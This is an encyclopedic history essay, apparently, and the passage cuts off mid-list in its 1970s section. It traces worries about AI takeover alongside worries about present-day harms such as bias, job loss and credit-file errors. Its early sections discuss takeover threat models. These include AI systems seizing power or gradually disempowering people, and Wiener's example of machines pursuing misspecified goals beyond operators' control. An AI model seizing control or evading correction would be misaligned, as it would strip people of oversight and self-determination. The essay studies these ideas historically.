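# Warnings of machine takeover and concern for present-day harms in the history of artificial intelligence

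## Two kinds of concern about AI and the claim that one displaces the other

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to build machines that can do things people need intelligence to do, such as translating a letter or recognising a face. It became a research field with a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and people have worried about it in two different ways ever since. Some have warned that machines might escape human control. Others have pointed to harm that computers were already causing, as when a bank's computer turns down a borrower because of a stranger's debts. Many critics hold that the first worry has drawn attention away from the second. This criticism combines several claims, and nobody can check them without first defining the two worries and what "drawn away" would mean.

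### Takeover, extinction and the harms of today

*Takeover* means a future in which AI systems, rather than people, hold decisive control over human affairs. For example, AI systems that run a country's army, banks and power stations might stop obeying the government, with nobody able to make them obey. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three kinds of loss that people could suffer in a takeover. In what he calls domination, AI systems have illegitimate power over people and can make them do what they otherwise would not. Incapacitation leaves people unable to build decent lives for themselves, or even to find food and shelter. Disenfranchisement leaves humanity as a species with no influence over the direction of civilisation, though individuals could presumably still live in great comfort.

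Bales reserves the word "takeover" for cases where AI systems actively seize power. His usage excludes a clique of humans using AI to rule everyone else, and a world that AI has made too complicated for anyone to steer. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises a slower route, described by Kulveit and colleagues, in which the economy, culture and the state each drift away from human preferences without any seizure of power. If the drift goes far enough, the end state is the same. The likelihood of these outcomes is disputed. Bales guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably, and he concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI. He calls the case for such AI speculative.

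A *superintelligence* is a machine intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) put it in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it does only one thing. Bostrom also excluded companies and the scientific community, because they are not intellects and are bad at much that one person does easily, such as holding a real-time conversation. An *intelligence explosion* is the conjectured process in which machines design better machines, so that capability grows very fast and perhaps reaches superintelligence. Takeover does not strictly require a superintelligence, though. Bales allows for many cooperating systems, each better than people at something different.

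An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Bostrom (2002) arrived at the idea in *Existential Risks* by sorting risks according to how many people they affect and how severely. Car theft is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal. Even a conventional world war falls outside the category, because humanity could recover from it. In his AI example, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

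Extinction is only half of that definition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost any meaningful influence over civilisation's direction. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues observed in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) that the public debate is mostly about extinction, and proposed using the term mainly in that sense. A permanent takeover that left everyone alive and comfortable could count as an existential catastrophe for Bostrom, but not in their narrower sense. Extinction is also possible without a takeover, for instance if a terrorist used AI to design a sufficiently lethal pathogen.

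Few participants in the debate keep these things apart. Swoboda and colleagues found that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who warns of such risks, apparently treats "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms, and that Joy Buolamwini, a critic of the focus on them, shifts between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence. Some of the confusion comes from a difference in usage. In the glossary to *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), "existential" can also describe a risk to the existence of one person or community.

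*Present-day harms* are harms from computer or AI systems already in use. One example is a chatbot disclosing a customer's medical history. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) lists many others, including deepfakes that mislead voters and the carbon footprint of training AI systems.

*Algorithmic bias* means systematic and unfair differences in how a computer system treats groups of people, as when a hiring program ranks women below equally qualified men. *Data quality* is how accurate, complete, representative and well labelled a system's data are. A credit file that lists a stranger's debts is an example of bad data. Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets a data quality standard for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Their data sets must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and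 complete", as quoted in Davenport (2025), *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 10* page omits "to the best extent possible", which makes the rule sound much stricter than it is.

Bias and bad data overlap, but either can occur without the other. The Act's preamble, as reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67* page, counts labels as part of the data and lists preventing discrimination as one reason to have good data. But a stranger's debts could be recorded in anyone's file by mistake, leaving no group worse off than another. And a hiring program trained on accurate records can learn to prefer men if the employer preferred them.

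### The labels "near-term" and "long-term"

Two research communities have formed around these worries. *AI ethics* focuses on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of deployed systems. *AI safety* focuses on keeping increasingly capable systems reliable and under control, including to prevent existential risk. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe the two communities as diagnosing harm differently. When a system does damage, a safety researcher often suspects that its makers gave it the wrong objective, while an ethics researcher is more likely to see old inequalities that the system has absorbed and spread, and to ask whose interests the objective served.

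Both names are a little unfair. As Bristow and colleagues remark, caring about people in the distant future is also an ethical position. And using the word "safety" only for extinction implies that a biased police system doesn't affect the safety of the people it picks out. The concerns are also decades older than the two communities, so a history of the concerns has to cover more than those communities.

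The two concerns are also commonly labelled by time, with present-day harms called "near-term" and takeover "long-term". Bristow and colleagues object that bias, inequality and discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future, while failures to control AI systems could do significant harm within a decade, "if not already". They also dislike the labels' connotations, since "near-term" suggests that people concerned with present-day harms are short-sighted, and people concerned with takeover can use "long-term" to congratulate themselves on their foresight.

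Häggström, a mathematician who says he sympathizes mostly with the safety side, wanted to drop the vocabulary altogether. The most ambitious forecast of 2020 had a median date for transformative AI about three decades away. By June 2024, when he was writing, many estimates had fallen to single-digit years, and he thought it confusing to call something "long-term" when leading experts believed it might happen within the decade. Those forecasts may be wrong, but his objection holds as long as informed people believe them, because the label then assumes an answer to a question that is still open.

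The most careful criticism of the distinction predates that shift. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, reviewed the definitions then in use and found them inconsistent. A 2017 guide by Miles Brundage, for instance, defined near-term issues by timing, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only, or to a much greater extent, with far more advanced AI. Prunkl and Whittlestone concluded that each label stands for a cluster of features that usually occur together but do not have to.

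Prunkl and Whittlestone thought this division led researchers to overlook whatever fell between the clusters and to misread each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom that experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never assumed it was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the two sides really disagreed about how important and how tractable it was to work on the risk in advance, which arguing over dates could not reveal.

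In place of the two labels, they proposed four dimensions. *Capabilities* concerns how advanced the AI is. A crash caused by today's narrow driving software lies near one end, and anything that requires a superintelligence lies at the other. *Impacts* concerns how far ahead the effects reach. Their paper gives the example of injustice from current algorithms that worsens inequality for a very long time, perhaps irreversibly. Neither "near-term" nor "long-term" fits this case, because the lasting effects come from existing technology. *Certainty* concerns how well anyone understands the problem. The computer scientist Andrew Ng put advanced AI at the speculative extreme when he compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. *Extremity* concerns scale, with human extinction at the top end.

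Each dimension is a spectrum, and the dimensions are not fully independent, since studying very large effects often means accepting speculation. Prunkl and Whittlestone treat the first two as different things that "near" and "long" might mean, and the last two as reasons people choose their subject. They placed most of their own research in the medium-to-long-term impacts of near-to-medium-term capabilities, because few others were working on them.

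Disagreements about values and facts underlie all four. One person may believe that the living have a stronger claim on us than people who do not yet exist, or that the worst off come first. Someone who puts the worst off first will probably work on social justice whatever they think about certainty and scale. Others disagree about facts, above all how fast AI will advance and whether anybody can do useful work on a problem before it arrives. Either kind of disagreement alone can lead two people to choose different research.

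### What "displaces" could mean

The best-known objection to talk of machine takeover is the *distraction argument*. According to this argument, such talk takes attention, talent and money away from harms that AI systems are doing now, many of them to people who were already disadvantaged, and so reduces the pressure on companies and politicians to correct those harms.

The opposite argument is that present-day harms are trivial compared with extinction, which would end every human life and prevent all future ones. On this view, working on those harms while machines become harder to control takes effort away from the one problem that allows no second attempt.

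Bristow and colleagues also record the opposite worry, that working on present-day harms is like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. This worry may stem from a 2002 paper in which Bostrom called even the worst wars and epidemics "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", from the perspective of humankind as a whole, though he was not writing about biased software. Part of the reasoning comes from *longtermism*, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that ranking extinction first then has consequences well beyond AI, because poverty, global health and climate change compete for the same effort. Some people who rank extinction first still want present-day harms addressed. Häggström quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of today's AI methods, who called replacement by smarter machines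 the more serious threat and in the same sentence said that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently".

The mirror image is a judgement about what matters most, which no count of newspaper articles could settle. The distraction argument includes a causal claim, that one concern reduces what the other receives. Roytburg and Miller name talent, funding and attention as the resources affected. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes a struggle over attention, public awareness, preparedness and funding. To check the causal claim against the record, it helps to separate five arenas: news coverage, public worry, researchers, money and lawmaking.

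Even within one arena, a growing share for one concern does not show that the other has lost anything. Suppose newspapers print 100 stories about the dangers of AI in one year, 80 on present-day harms and 20 on takeover, and 300 the next year, half on each. The share about present-day harms has fallen from 80 to 50 per cent, but the number of those stories has almost doubled, from 80 to 150. Whether the takeover stories displaced any of them depends on how many stories about present-day harms the papers would have run otherwise, which nobody can observe. If they would have run 240, the critics are right. If they would have run 90, the alarm about takeover increased coverage of present-day harms. Häggström makes the same point in general terms. If the total amount of attention is fixed, one field can gain only at the other's expense, but if interest in one field increases the total, some of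 that interest may spill over to the other. He calls the direction of the effect an empirical question.

The answer may differ across the five arenas, because the pool of attention or resources is more fixed in some than in others. A fixed pool is most plausible on front pages, where room is limited, although AI as a whole can push other subjects off the page. Someone who tells a pollster that they fear losing control of AI can also fear a biased hiring program, and may fear it more because they have thought about AI. Researchers have limited time, but new people enter the field, and some of them would otherwise have worked on neither problem. A public research fund with a set budget has to take from one programme to give to another, whereas a philanthropist who cares only about extinction might never have paid for work on fairness. Lawmakers also have limited time, but they can address both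 concerns in one statute, and a rule requiring testing before release could serve both. So extinction might dominate the newspapers in a year when legislators pass only rules on data and discrimination, or newspapers might cover both concerns equally while most of the grant money goes to one.

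## Warnings of machine control and fears for jobs, 1950–1966

In August 1955 four researchers finished a funding request to bring ten people to Dartmouth College for two months the following summer. John McCarthy taught mathematics there, and Marvin Minsky was a young mathematician at Harvard who had built a machine that simulated learning in nerve cells. Nathaniel Rochester managed research at IBM, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) was based on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The four wanted to find out how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves.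 They thought a well-chosen group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these in one summer.

The proposal contains no warnings. None of its seven topics, which run from neural networks to creativity, concerns machines escaping control, people losing their jobs or anyone being harmed by a wrong answer. Because it was a funding request, the omission proves little about what McCarthy and his three colleagues privately thought. Under the topic of self-improvement, they wrote that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, and they suggested studying this abstractly. Ten years later, the mathematician I. J. Good used the same idea to predict that machines would leave humanity far behind.

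*Funding a Revolution* (1999), a National Research Council report, says the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the Dartmouth workshop, mainly for the academics' summer salaries and expenses, while firms paid their own staff. Robert Morison, the foundation's director for biological and medical research, doubted the idea and pressed McCarthy and Shannon to widen the range of participants. The Air Force had already paid for most of the work on the Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program that Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had developed by the time of the workshop. From 1962 the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) spent far more. Project MAC, a computing project it funded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), put roughly a third of its $2.3 million annual budget into AI, about a hundred times the Rockefeller grant each year.

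The MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener, the best-known writer on such machines, gave the most developed warning of these years about losing control of them. In the 1940s he had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He had no part in organising the Dartmouth workshop. The encyclopedia article *Dartmouth workshop* reports that the organiser, McCarthy, did not want to accept Wiener as a guru or have to argue with him.

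### From Butler's satire to Wiener's argument

The idea that machines might rule people is older than the computer. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then farming sheep in New Zealand, published a newspaper letter that applied Darwin's theory to machines. He wrote that machines were evolving faster than animals and would one day rule the world, so people should destroy them all. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant it.

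The British mathematician Alan Turing took up Butler's idea in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He expected machines to overtake people quickly once they could think, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He said people would have to expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He also predicted opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, but thought they were probably mistaken, since they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines. Turing did not explain how machines would take control or propose a way to prevent it.

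Wiener did offer an explanation, first in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959 and then in the journal *Science*. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) began by disputing the popular reassurance that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it, and the conclusion people drew from it, that a machine must always remain open to human correction. His evidence was a program that played checkers (draughts).

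Arthur Samuel had written the program at IBM. A simple game-playing program scores each possible move by adding up features of the resulting position, such as pieces gained and freedom to move, each multiplied by a fixed weight. It might count three points for a captured piece and one point for each move open to it afterwards. A capture that leaves four moves then scores seven, and a quiet move that leaves eight moves scores eight, so the program plays the quiet move. A learning program also looks through its past games for the weights that best separate wins from losses. If captures turn out to go with winning, it might raise their weight to six. The capture then scores ten, so the program plays it instead, without anyone having told it to change.

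Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* reported in 1959 that a program could learn to beat the person who wrote it after only eight or ten hours of play. Samuel had supplied the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features, but not how much each feature mattered or whether it was good or bad. Wiener concluded that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. The phrase seems too strong, since Samuel could have switched the computer off between moves, and Wiener himself noted that the programs were clumsy at finishing off an opponent. Wiener had established that a maker could fail to foresee what his own machine would do.

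Speed makes this lack of foresight dangerous. Wiener granted that people might in principle come to understand any machine they built, but the understanding could arrive long after the machine had finished its task, just as a driver may react too late to keep the car from hitting a wall. An off switch does not solve the problem, because an operator who does not know what a fast machine is doing will not know when to turn it off. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be healthy but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense the position of his body.

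Meanwhile, the machine carries out its instructions, and Wiener takes some of his examples of this from folklore. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation money from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son. Wiener's industrial version is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner is bankrupted by a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

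Wiener thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. They would have to train on war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. A war game needs rules for who has won, and if those rules do not match what the country really wants, the machine may find a policy that wins under the rules but sacrifices everything else, including national survival. Wiener advised making certain, before starting any machine too fast to interrupt, that its purpose is the one "which we really desire".

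Neither example needs a machine that is cleverer than people or has wishes of its own, and the bottle factory is fast but has no intelligence at all. Wiener's comparison with slavery is a different and weaker argument. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, he wrote, and "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He imagined clever Greek slaves running the lives of their duller Roman masters, and thought that Butler's catastrophe came nearer as machines became more capable. But a Greek philosopher in Rome had interests of his own before he was enslaved, and Wiener gave no reason to expect that a machine would acquire any. He also thought that the brain would remain better than the machine at some level of reasoning for a long time, so a machine revolt would come much later than the bottle maker's bankruptcy.

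### Samuel's refutation

Samuel published a refutation in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces a passage in which he insisted that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and puts out nothing "which has not been put in", except when it malfunctions. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified, and that to believe otherwise was to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion. The press covered both men. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces the headline "Machines That Think Held Evil", about Wiener, and one from 1960 in which IBM's experts promised that electronic brains would not take over the world. Samuel's employer sold computers and so had a commercial interest in his answer, but he also knew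 the program better than anyone else.

Samuel's answer rebuts the slave example, because a machine whose intentions all come from its programmer has none of its own with which to rebel. It doesn't rebut the bottle factory example, in which the machine ruins the owner by carrying out the intentions its programmer gave it. Samuel and Wiener were using "put in" in different senses. As Samuel said, everything the checkers program did followed from instructions he had written. That doesn't mean he had anticipated their results, and his own paper describes weights that he did not know when he started.

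Samuel came close to conceding this in an interview four years later. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, a long article in *Fortune*, Burck (1964) reports Samuel's explanation of why the program beat him. The program used no information or techniques unavailable to a person, but it took only a few seconds to do an unimaginative analysis that would take a human years. The explanation was meant to be reassuring, but Wiener was worried about exactly this gap of years between a machine's decision and human understanding of it.

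Samuel and Wiener disagreed about whether people must understand a capability before a machine can have it. Samuel expected machines that would modify their own rules, program other machines and even design more powerful ones. This did not alarm him, because he thought a machine could do such things only after somebody had shown it how, and to show it people would need to understand still more than they already did. Human understanding would therefore always stay ahead of machine capability, and the human originator would "necessarily be on top". If he was right, the danger Wiener described could hardly arise. Wiener thought capability could get ahead of understanding, because a learning machine needs instructions only for how to learn.

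Even then, some evidence supported Wiener. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, a machine loosely modelled on nerve cells, got better at recognising letters by automatically strengthening the connections that had led to correct answers, so nobody had to work out the connections beforehand. Samuel acknowledged to Burck that such methods might in theory produce a machine that acted independently of people, but he put the chance at about that of every American having a heart attack on the same night. The article supports him with an estimate that copying the brain at five cents a cell and one cent a connection would cost more than $1 quintillion. But its own figures of 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each give a total of about $10.5 billion. Even with 10,000 connections per cell, the total would be only about $1 trillion, a millionth of the article's estimate.

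Samuel never changed his mind. He had written in the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) that the subject was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments written for the mathematician P. R. Masani on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later view of automation "an almost paranoid obsession" and his fears "largely unjustified". He much preferred the Wiener of 1952, who had said that machines threatened people only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities", not through any will of their own. But Wiener's example of a bottle factory that follows a foolish order until its owner is bankrupt fits that description well. Wiener's view had changed less than Samuel thought. By 1960 he expected much more capable machines, so he expected human stupidity to do more damage.

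### Good's intelligence explosion

In Wiener's examples, people build a machine and then fail to keep up with it. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the war, asked what would happen if machines also built the machines. His best-known statement of the argument is the 1965 article "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an *ultraintelligent machine* as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*). This is close to what people now call a superintelligence.

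His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. People will eventually build an ultraintelligent machine. Good thought it "more probable than not" that this would happen in the twentieth century.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so by definition an ultraintelligent machine does it better than any person.
3. It can therefore design a machine better than itself, which can design a better one again.
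4. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Step 1 is a forecast, and Good changed his dates over time. In 1959, as Muehlhauser records, he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he named 1978 and a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 his date for an ultraintelligent machine was 1994, plus or minus ten years. The missed dates count against Good as a forecaster but don't affect the other steps, which describe what such a machine would do whenever it came.

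Step 2 is true by definition. The weak point is the move from step 3 to step 4. A machine that is better than people at designing machines need not be able to improve on itself, and if it can, the gains may shrink with each generation. Suppose the first machine scores 100. If each machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent better, the eighth successor scores more than 200 and the scores grow without limit. But if the first redesign adds 10 points, the second 5, the third 2.5 and so on, the score never reaches 120. Good gave no reason to expect the first pattern. Somebody also has to build each new design, and at $500 million apiece, the people with the money and factories would keep some control over what happened next.

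The proviso is just as hard to satisfy. It makes human control depend on advice from the machine, and people can rely on that advice only if the machine is already docile. Good did not say how to make it docile. He also did not want work on such machines to stop, since his article opens by claiming that humanity's survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Writers on superintelligence made his argument central to their case from the late 1980s onwards. In 1965 few people outside science fiction discussed the point, as Good complained.

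Several founders of AI agreed with him about what machines would be able to do. In 1961 Minsky said he was very optimistic and that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He told *Fortune* readers that intelligent machines would quite possibly dominate a coming era, which he saw as the success of the research programme. In 1959 Good had also mentioned, as good news, that one consequence of the explosion would be that people no longer needed to work.

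### The fear for jobs

American unions were fighting over the effect of automatic machinery on jobs. The AFL-CIO, the national union federation, campaigned for a 30-hour week at 40 hours' pay, according to The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020). Walter Reuther, who led the car workers, doubted that Americans were ready to use so much leisure "intelligently", so he pushed instead for a guaranteed annual wage, which would give employers less reason to replace men with machines.

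Experts disagreed about whether machines were causing unemployment. The American Interest describes two camps. *Expansionists* thought that people were out of work because demand was weak, and *structuralists* thought that automation was the main cause. The right remedy depends on the cause. A tax cut that gets people spending will put a laid-off machinist back to work if demand is weak, but if automation has abolished his trade, he needs retraining, because the new jobs will go to other people. Reuther at first took a position between the two camps, then moved towards the structuralists as factory jobs kept disappearing.

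In a 1957 talk to operations researchers, published the next year, the AI researchers Simon and Newell said that machines that think, learn and create already existed. They expected these machines to handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music of some aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs or statements about them. Garvey (2018) recounts in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* that the mathematician Richard Bellman objected that this was magnificent but "not scientific writing". Simon and Newell replied that responsible scientists had a duty to alert society's leaders to developments only a decade away.

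A scientist who expects an upheaval in ten years should say so, but should also give reasons that other scientists can check, and Bellman found none in the forecast. Simon still stood by it in 1964, three years before its deadline. A computer beat the reigning chess champion in a match in 1997, thirty years late. ARPA had already lost patience with such promises and cut AI funding in the 1970s.

Simon was more careful about work. Muehlhauser points out that people often quote his 1960 sentence that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" without what follows it. Simon went on to apply the economic doctrine of *comparative advantage*, under which people keep the jobs where machines have the smallest advantage, even if machines are better at every job. If a machine keeps accounts a hundred times better than a clerk but drives an earthmover only slightly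 better than a driver, it will do the accounts and a person will do the driving. Simon expected people to keep rough manual work, the operation of some machinery and face-to-face service jobs. Comparative advantage explains how work would be divided, but it does not guarantee that people's jobs would pay enough to live on.

Garvey argues that such promises both won ARPA funding and contributed directly to the fear for jobs. The evidence for either effect is thin. According to the National Research Council, ARPA had its own reason to fund AI, because J. C. R. Licklider, who ran its computing office, considered AI a key to better military command-and-control systems. To show the fear for jobs, Garvey cites a Labor Department bibliography of more than 800 publications from 1956 to 1963. But the bibliography covered automation and other technological change in general, and workers whose plants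 had installed automatic machinery had reason to worry regardless of theorem-proving programs.

President Kennedy called technological unemployment the major domestic challenge of the 1960s. In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution sent President Johnson a memorandum about revolutions in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with automatic machinery. The committee argued that cybernated industry could produce almost unlimited goods with less and less labour. It said most people could then no longer rely on a job for income, so the government should guarantee an income as a right. The committee also warned that Black Americans were demanding access to paid work that was disappearing even for white workers.

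Johnson got a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress later that year. In its 1966 report, the commission mostly agreed with the expansionists. It found that technology destroyed particular jobs but not work in general, and that slow growth in demand was the main reason for the high unemployment of the preceding years. It still recommended public jobs and a minimum income for people who did not benefit from growth. By then a booming economy had brought unemployment below 4 per cent, which made the committee's prediction look premature at best.

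### Wiener's two warnings

Wiener wrote about both job losses and machine control. In an essay drafted for the *New York Times* in 1949, which the paper did not publish at the time, he warned of factories almost without employees and of an "industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty". In the same essay, as quoted by Freethink, he predicted that machines would do what people asked and "not what we ought to ask them to do". In the preface to *God and Golem, Inc*, dated August 1963, he began his discussion of social effects with unemployment, which he called "no longer conjectural". He then turned to machines that learn and machines that reproduce themselves.

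In a February 1964 interview with *U.S. News & World Report*, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Norbert Wiener connected the fear of machine control with the fear of job losses. Asked whether computers might get the upper hand, he said there was definitely a danger, which he blamed on intellectual laziness and the worship of gadgets. If people let machines become smarter than they were, he said, "that will be suicide", not assassination. He thought people were using computers intelligently in only about 10 per cent of cases. He also repeated his warning about war games. Asked whether future machines would take many more jobs, he answered, "They will", and said people would have to stop valuing a man by his job.

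In 1960 Wiener had used the overproducing factory to illustrate a machine that follows a bad instruction too literally. In that interview he used it to criticize economic policy. Automation made it easy for a factory to produce more than the whole market could consume, he argued, so automation no longer suited an economy that left everything to competition. In both versions people start a powerful process without deciding what they want from it, and Wiener thought this failure could lead both to losing control of a machine and to putting a city out of work.

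### Which concern carried more weight

Burck's ranking of three fears about computers, published in *Fortune* in October 1964, is a useful guide to opinion in the business press. He described unemployment as the one that worried "the columnists and commentators" and thought it overblown. The second was that computers would outwit people and humiliate them. The third was that people would hand over important decisions, including moral ones, because computers answered so neatly.

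Of the fears in the article, this last one is the closest to the later concern with biased or badly informed decisions. David Johnson, of the University of Washington, and the psychologist Arthur Kobler had described it in *Science*. Their example was a computer that plots a highway's route from physical measurements and ignores the ugliness the road will create, because nobody has entered ugliness as a factor. They thought that a tidy answer tempted officials to skip the value judgement and leave the decision to the machine to avoid responsibility for it. In 1964 Burck granted that they had a point, but complained that their warnings about everyday computing came from "supposition and extrapolation" and not from experience. In later decades people would make the same complaint about predictions of takeover.

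On the available evidence, jobs mattered far more than machine control in the public debate. The conservative journal Modern Age reported that more than 500 newspapers and magazines had discussed the Triple Revolution memorandum in about a year. Nobody seems to have made a similar count for Wiener's warning, and one widely publicised document is a poor sample of a decade's news, so the size of the gap in coverage is uncertain. In government, jobs were clearly the greater concern. Two presidents took up the fear of job losses, unions used their bargaining power to address it, and a national commission studied it. Wiener's article in *Science* drew a rebuttal four months later and some alarming headlines, but neither president set up a comparable body to study machine control.

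There is little sign that either concern drew attention away from the other. Nobody has shown that federal officials would have listened to Wiener if they had been less busy with unemployment. The press often covered the two subjects together. *Fortune* discussed both in one series on computers, and the interviewer who came to ask Wiener about machines taking over also asked him about jobs.

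## Data banks, credit files and a biased admissions program, 1965–1996

In 1964 Burck had complained that warnings about everyday computing were based on supposition, but within a year the critics had a definite plan to object to. In April 1965 a committee of the Social Science Research Council recommended that the US government set up a national data center. According to Kraus's *Statistical Dèjá Vu* (2013), the committee had found that twenty federal agencies held more than 600 major sets of data, on about 100 million punch cards and 30,000 computer tapes. The public had paid for all of it, but researchers had trouble using the data or even learning what existed. The committee, under the Yale economist Richard Ruggles, wanted one center to preserve the tapes and supply scholars with aggregate results.

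The Bureau of the Budget hired a consultant, Edgar Dunn, to study the plan. In December 1965 he reported that gathering the tapes in one place would not be enough. He argued that researchers most needed "record association", the ability to connect data in one file with related data in another. For example, an economist measuring how much schooling raises earnings needs both facts about the same people, but one agency may have their earnings and another their years of schooling. Connecting the two files requires knowing whose records they are, and the combined record describes a person more fully than either agency's records could. A center that published only averages might therefore still have to hold detailed files on individuals.

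Cornelius Gallagher, a New Jersey congressman who chaired a House subcommittee on the invasion of privacy, opened hearings on the plan in July 1966. Flow's *The Great Society, Data Privacy, and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (2022) counts four hearings in the House and Senate over two years. The MIT Press Reader's *60 Years Ago, Congress Warned Us About the Surveillance State. What Happened?* quotes Gallagher's objection that storing and regrouping personal information went against the idea of forgiving and forgetting, because "the computer neither forgives nor forgets". Time magazine reported that he and others saw the center as a "computerized fact vampire" that would draw information from about 20 government bureaus.

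The objectors were mostly politicians, lawyers and writers, though a few engineers joined them. *The Computer and Invasion of Privacy (1966)* (2020), a blog post on the House hearings, quotes Paul Baran, who worked on computer networks at the RAND Corporation, as telling the committee that operators of shared computer systems would have to act themselves if their industry wanted to avoid outside regulation. Supporters of the center replied that only researchers would use the data. In Kraus's view, they never explained this well enough to a public already worried about wiretaps and psychological testing. The government did not build the center, and History News Network attributes this to a national outcry.

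Privacy dominated the argument, but the two sides also needed different things from the data. Data that are accurate enough for statistics can be far too inaccurate for decisions about individuals. If a file on 100 million people gives the wrong income for one person in a hundred, too high as often as too low, the average hardly changes and an economist can still use the file. But a million people have a false record, and any of them could lose a loan or a job if a lender or an employer consulted it.

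### Accuracy as a legal duty

Gallagher's subcommittee held hearings in March 1968 on commercial credit bureaus, which gather records of people's debts and sell reports on them to lenders, insurers and employers. Congress regulated these companies in 1970, four years before it passed a general law on the government's own files. The MIT Press Reader argues that Congress concentrated on the state's collection of data and paid too little attention to dangers elsewhere, but this is only partly true of the 1960s.

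The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 required credit bureaus to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" when preparing reports. Because the duty concerns procedures, an error in a report does not by itself violate the Act. Suppose a bureau matches debts to files by surname and city alone, and puts one John Smith's unpaid loan in another's file. If a simple check of birth dates would have prevented the mix-up, the bureau's procedure was probably unreasonable. If the error arose because a court clerk entered the wrong man's name and the bureau copied the entry accurately, the bureau may have complied with the Act.

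The Act also gave people ways to find and correct errors. A lender who turned someone down because of a credit report had to name the bureau that supplied it. The applicant could then learn the substance of the file and dispute an entry, and the bureau had to investigate again and delete whatever it found to be wrong or could not verify. Bureaus also had to leave most unfavourable items out of their reports after seven years. The Act's weakest point was that it placed no duty of accuracy on the shops and banks that sent information to the bureaus until Congress amended it in 1996.

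A federal advisory committee extended this approach to personal records of every kind. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare appointed it in 1972 under Willis Ware, a computer engineer at RAND. Its members included the law professor Arthur Miller and Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who soon became one of the best-known critics of AI research. Their 1973 report, "Records, Computers, and the Rights of Citizens", proposed a code of fair information practice with five principles:

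1. No organisation may keep a system of personal records whose very existence is secret.
2. People must be able to find out what information an organisation has about them and how it uses that information.
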